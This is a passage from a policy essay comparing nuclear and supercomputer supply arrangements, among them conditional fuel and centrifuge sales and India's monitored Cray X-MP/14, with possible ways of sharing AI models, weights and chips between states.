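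It has also never been tested on a state with a strong reason to force the box open, since France and the United States already had nuclear weapons and enrichment programmes of their own. The suppliers have been much less willing to trust other states. In 2004 President Bush announced that the United States would refuse to sell enrichment equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant, and the Heritage Foundation's *Assessing "Rights" Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* argues that Article IV leaves suppliers free to refuse such sales.

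A determined state may not need to open sealed centrifuges to learn how to build them. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp, who showed that a country with fairly modest technical skills could develop its own. Most countries that did so escaped detection. Russia supplied China with complete centrifuge plants from the 1990s, and China later built others with its own machines.

### A supercomputer for the monsoon

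In the mid-1980s India asked to buy an American supercomputer, the Cray X-MP/24. It wanted better forecasts of the monsoon, on which its harvests depend. The Pentagon feared that India would use the machine to design nuclear weapons or break codes, or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier.

In 1987 the Reagan administration offered India a compromise, the X-MP/14, which had one processor instead of two. It went to a weather forecasting centre in New Delhi. India had to agree to use the computer only for weather and related agricultural research, and not for nuclear, missile or code-breaking work. A security plan limited who could use the machine and let Americans monitor its operation.

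Monitoring was hard because a program that simulates the atmosphere and one that simulates an imploding bomb both calculate how fluids move under pressure. An inspector who saw only a list of running times could not tell them apart. The conditions relied on knowing who used the machine and what programs they ran, and on keeping it in a civilian building. India also needed Cray's engineers and spare parts to keep the machine running, which gave the US government some leverage. No public evidence has emerged that India broke the terms, so the arrangement seems to have worked as a sale.

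Sharing supercomputers on conditions did not keep India from building its own. In 1988 the government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing to build one, and in 1991 the centre presented the PARAM 8000, a parallel computer. Such computers get their speed by dividing a task among many cheap processors. The PARAM 8000 used British chips that anyone could buy. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, where India designs its nuclear weapons, built its own parallel machine at about the same time with Intel processors.

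The restrictions gave Indian engineers a reason to work faster and politicians a reason to fund them, as American limits had done for Japan's FS-X fighter. They were not the only cause, since India's aerospace laboratory had a small parallel computer working in 1986, before the Cray was on its way. The world was also moving towards parallel machines, so the components became cheaper every year regardless of American policy. The United States probably delayed the most sensitive Indian users by a few years, and India got its weather forecasts in the meantime. That is a respectable result for a payment meant to transfer a civilian benefit, though it would have been a poor one if the aim had been to keep India permanently dependent.

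### What carries over to AI

Each of these payments has a fairly close relative in AI.

| What the supplier provided | What it could later stop | What the recipient kept | Closest payment in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched reactor fuel | Future deliveries | Used fuel, which contains plutonium | Access to a hosted model |
| Reactor that runs on natural uranium | Heavy water and spare parts | The reactor and its plutonium | Model weights |
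| Training and published methods | Only later lessons | Everything its engineers had learned | Know-how |
| Sealed centrifuges | Maintenance and new machines | Uranium it had already enriched | Chips limited to approved models |
| Monitored supercomputer | Servicing and spare parts | Results of past calculations | Data centre run by the provider |

Used nuclear fuel and an AI model's answers pose the same difficulty for a supplier, because both are products of permitted use that contain something the recipient can extract for another purpose. Nuclear suppliers could ask for the used fuel back, as the Soviet Union often did with its allies, but a supplier of AI cannot take back a model's answers.

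The leverage Miller describes should carry over well to AI hardware. The supply of advanced AI chips depends on even fewer companies than the supply of reactor fuel does, and a large data centre is about as hard to hide as a power station.

Civilian and military uses are easier to separate in nuclear technology than in AI. A country with a power reactor still has to enrich its uranium much further or build a reprocessing plant before it has bomb material. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are hard to justify for a small energy programme, so American officials could recognise and block several sales of them in the 1970s. Some of the most worrying uses of AI need no extra equipment. A ministry that uses a model to repair its own software can use the same model to look for flaws in a rival's, so a leading state would have no comparable warning.

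Inspectors can also weigh nuclear material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and it tracks declared stocks with measurements, seals and cameras. These methods can fail to detect missing material at large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 per cent, 80 kilograms could be missing without anyone being sure, which is enough for ten bombs. But plutonium can't be copied, so any that is diverted is gone from the declared stock. Of the payments in AI, only chips can be counted in this way. A recipient of model weights, for example, can hold a thousand copies while showing an inspector one.

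AI models go out of date faster than centrifuge designs, which favours the AI leader. Iran was still running centrifuges based on a 1970s European design half a century later, so a single theft did damage for decades. An AI model that leaked two years ago adds almost nothing to what anyone can now download. The effects of a mistake with an AI payment may spread faster than those of a mistake with a centrifuge, but they should matter for less time unless the recipient used the AI to build something better.

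States that signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty knew what they were giving up, because nuclear weapons already existed and governments had seen their effects. The signatories still complain that the five nuclear powers have not disarmed, and three review conferences in a row have ended without an agreed text, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. A state that stopped its frontier AI programme today would be giving up something nobody has yet built, in return for benefits whose value it would have to guess. It would have even more reason than the signatories of 1968 to ask what the leading state was giving up.
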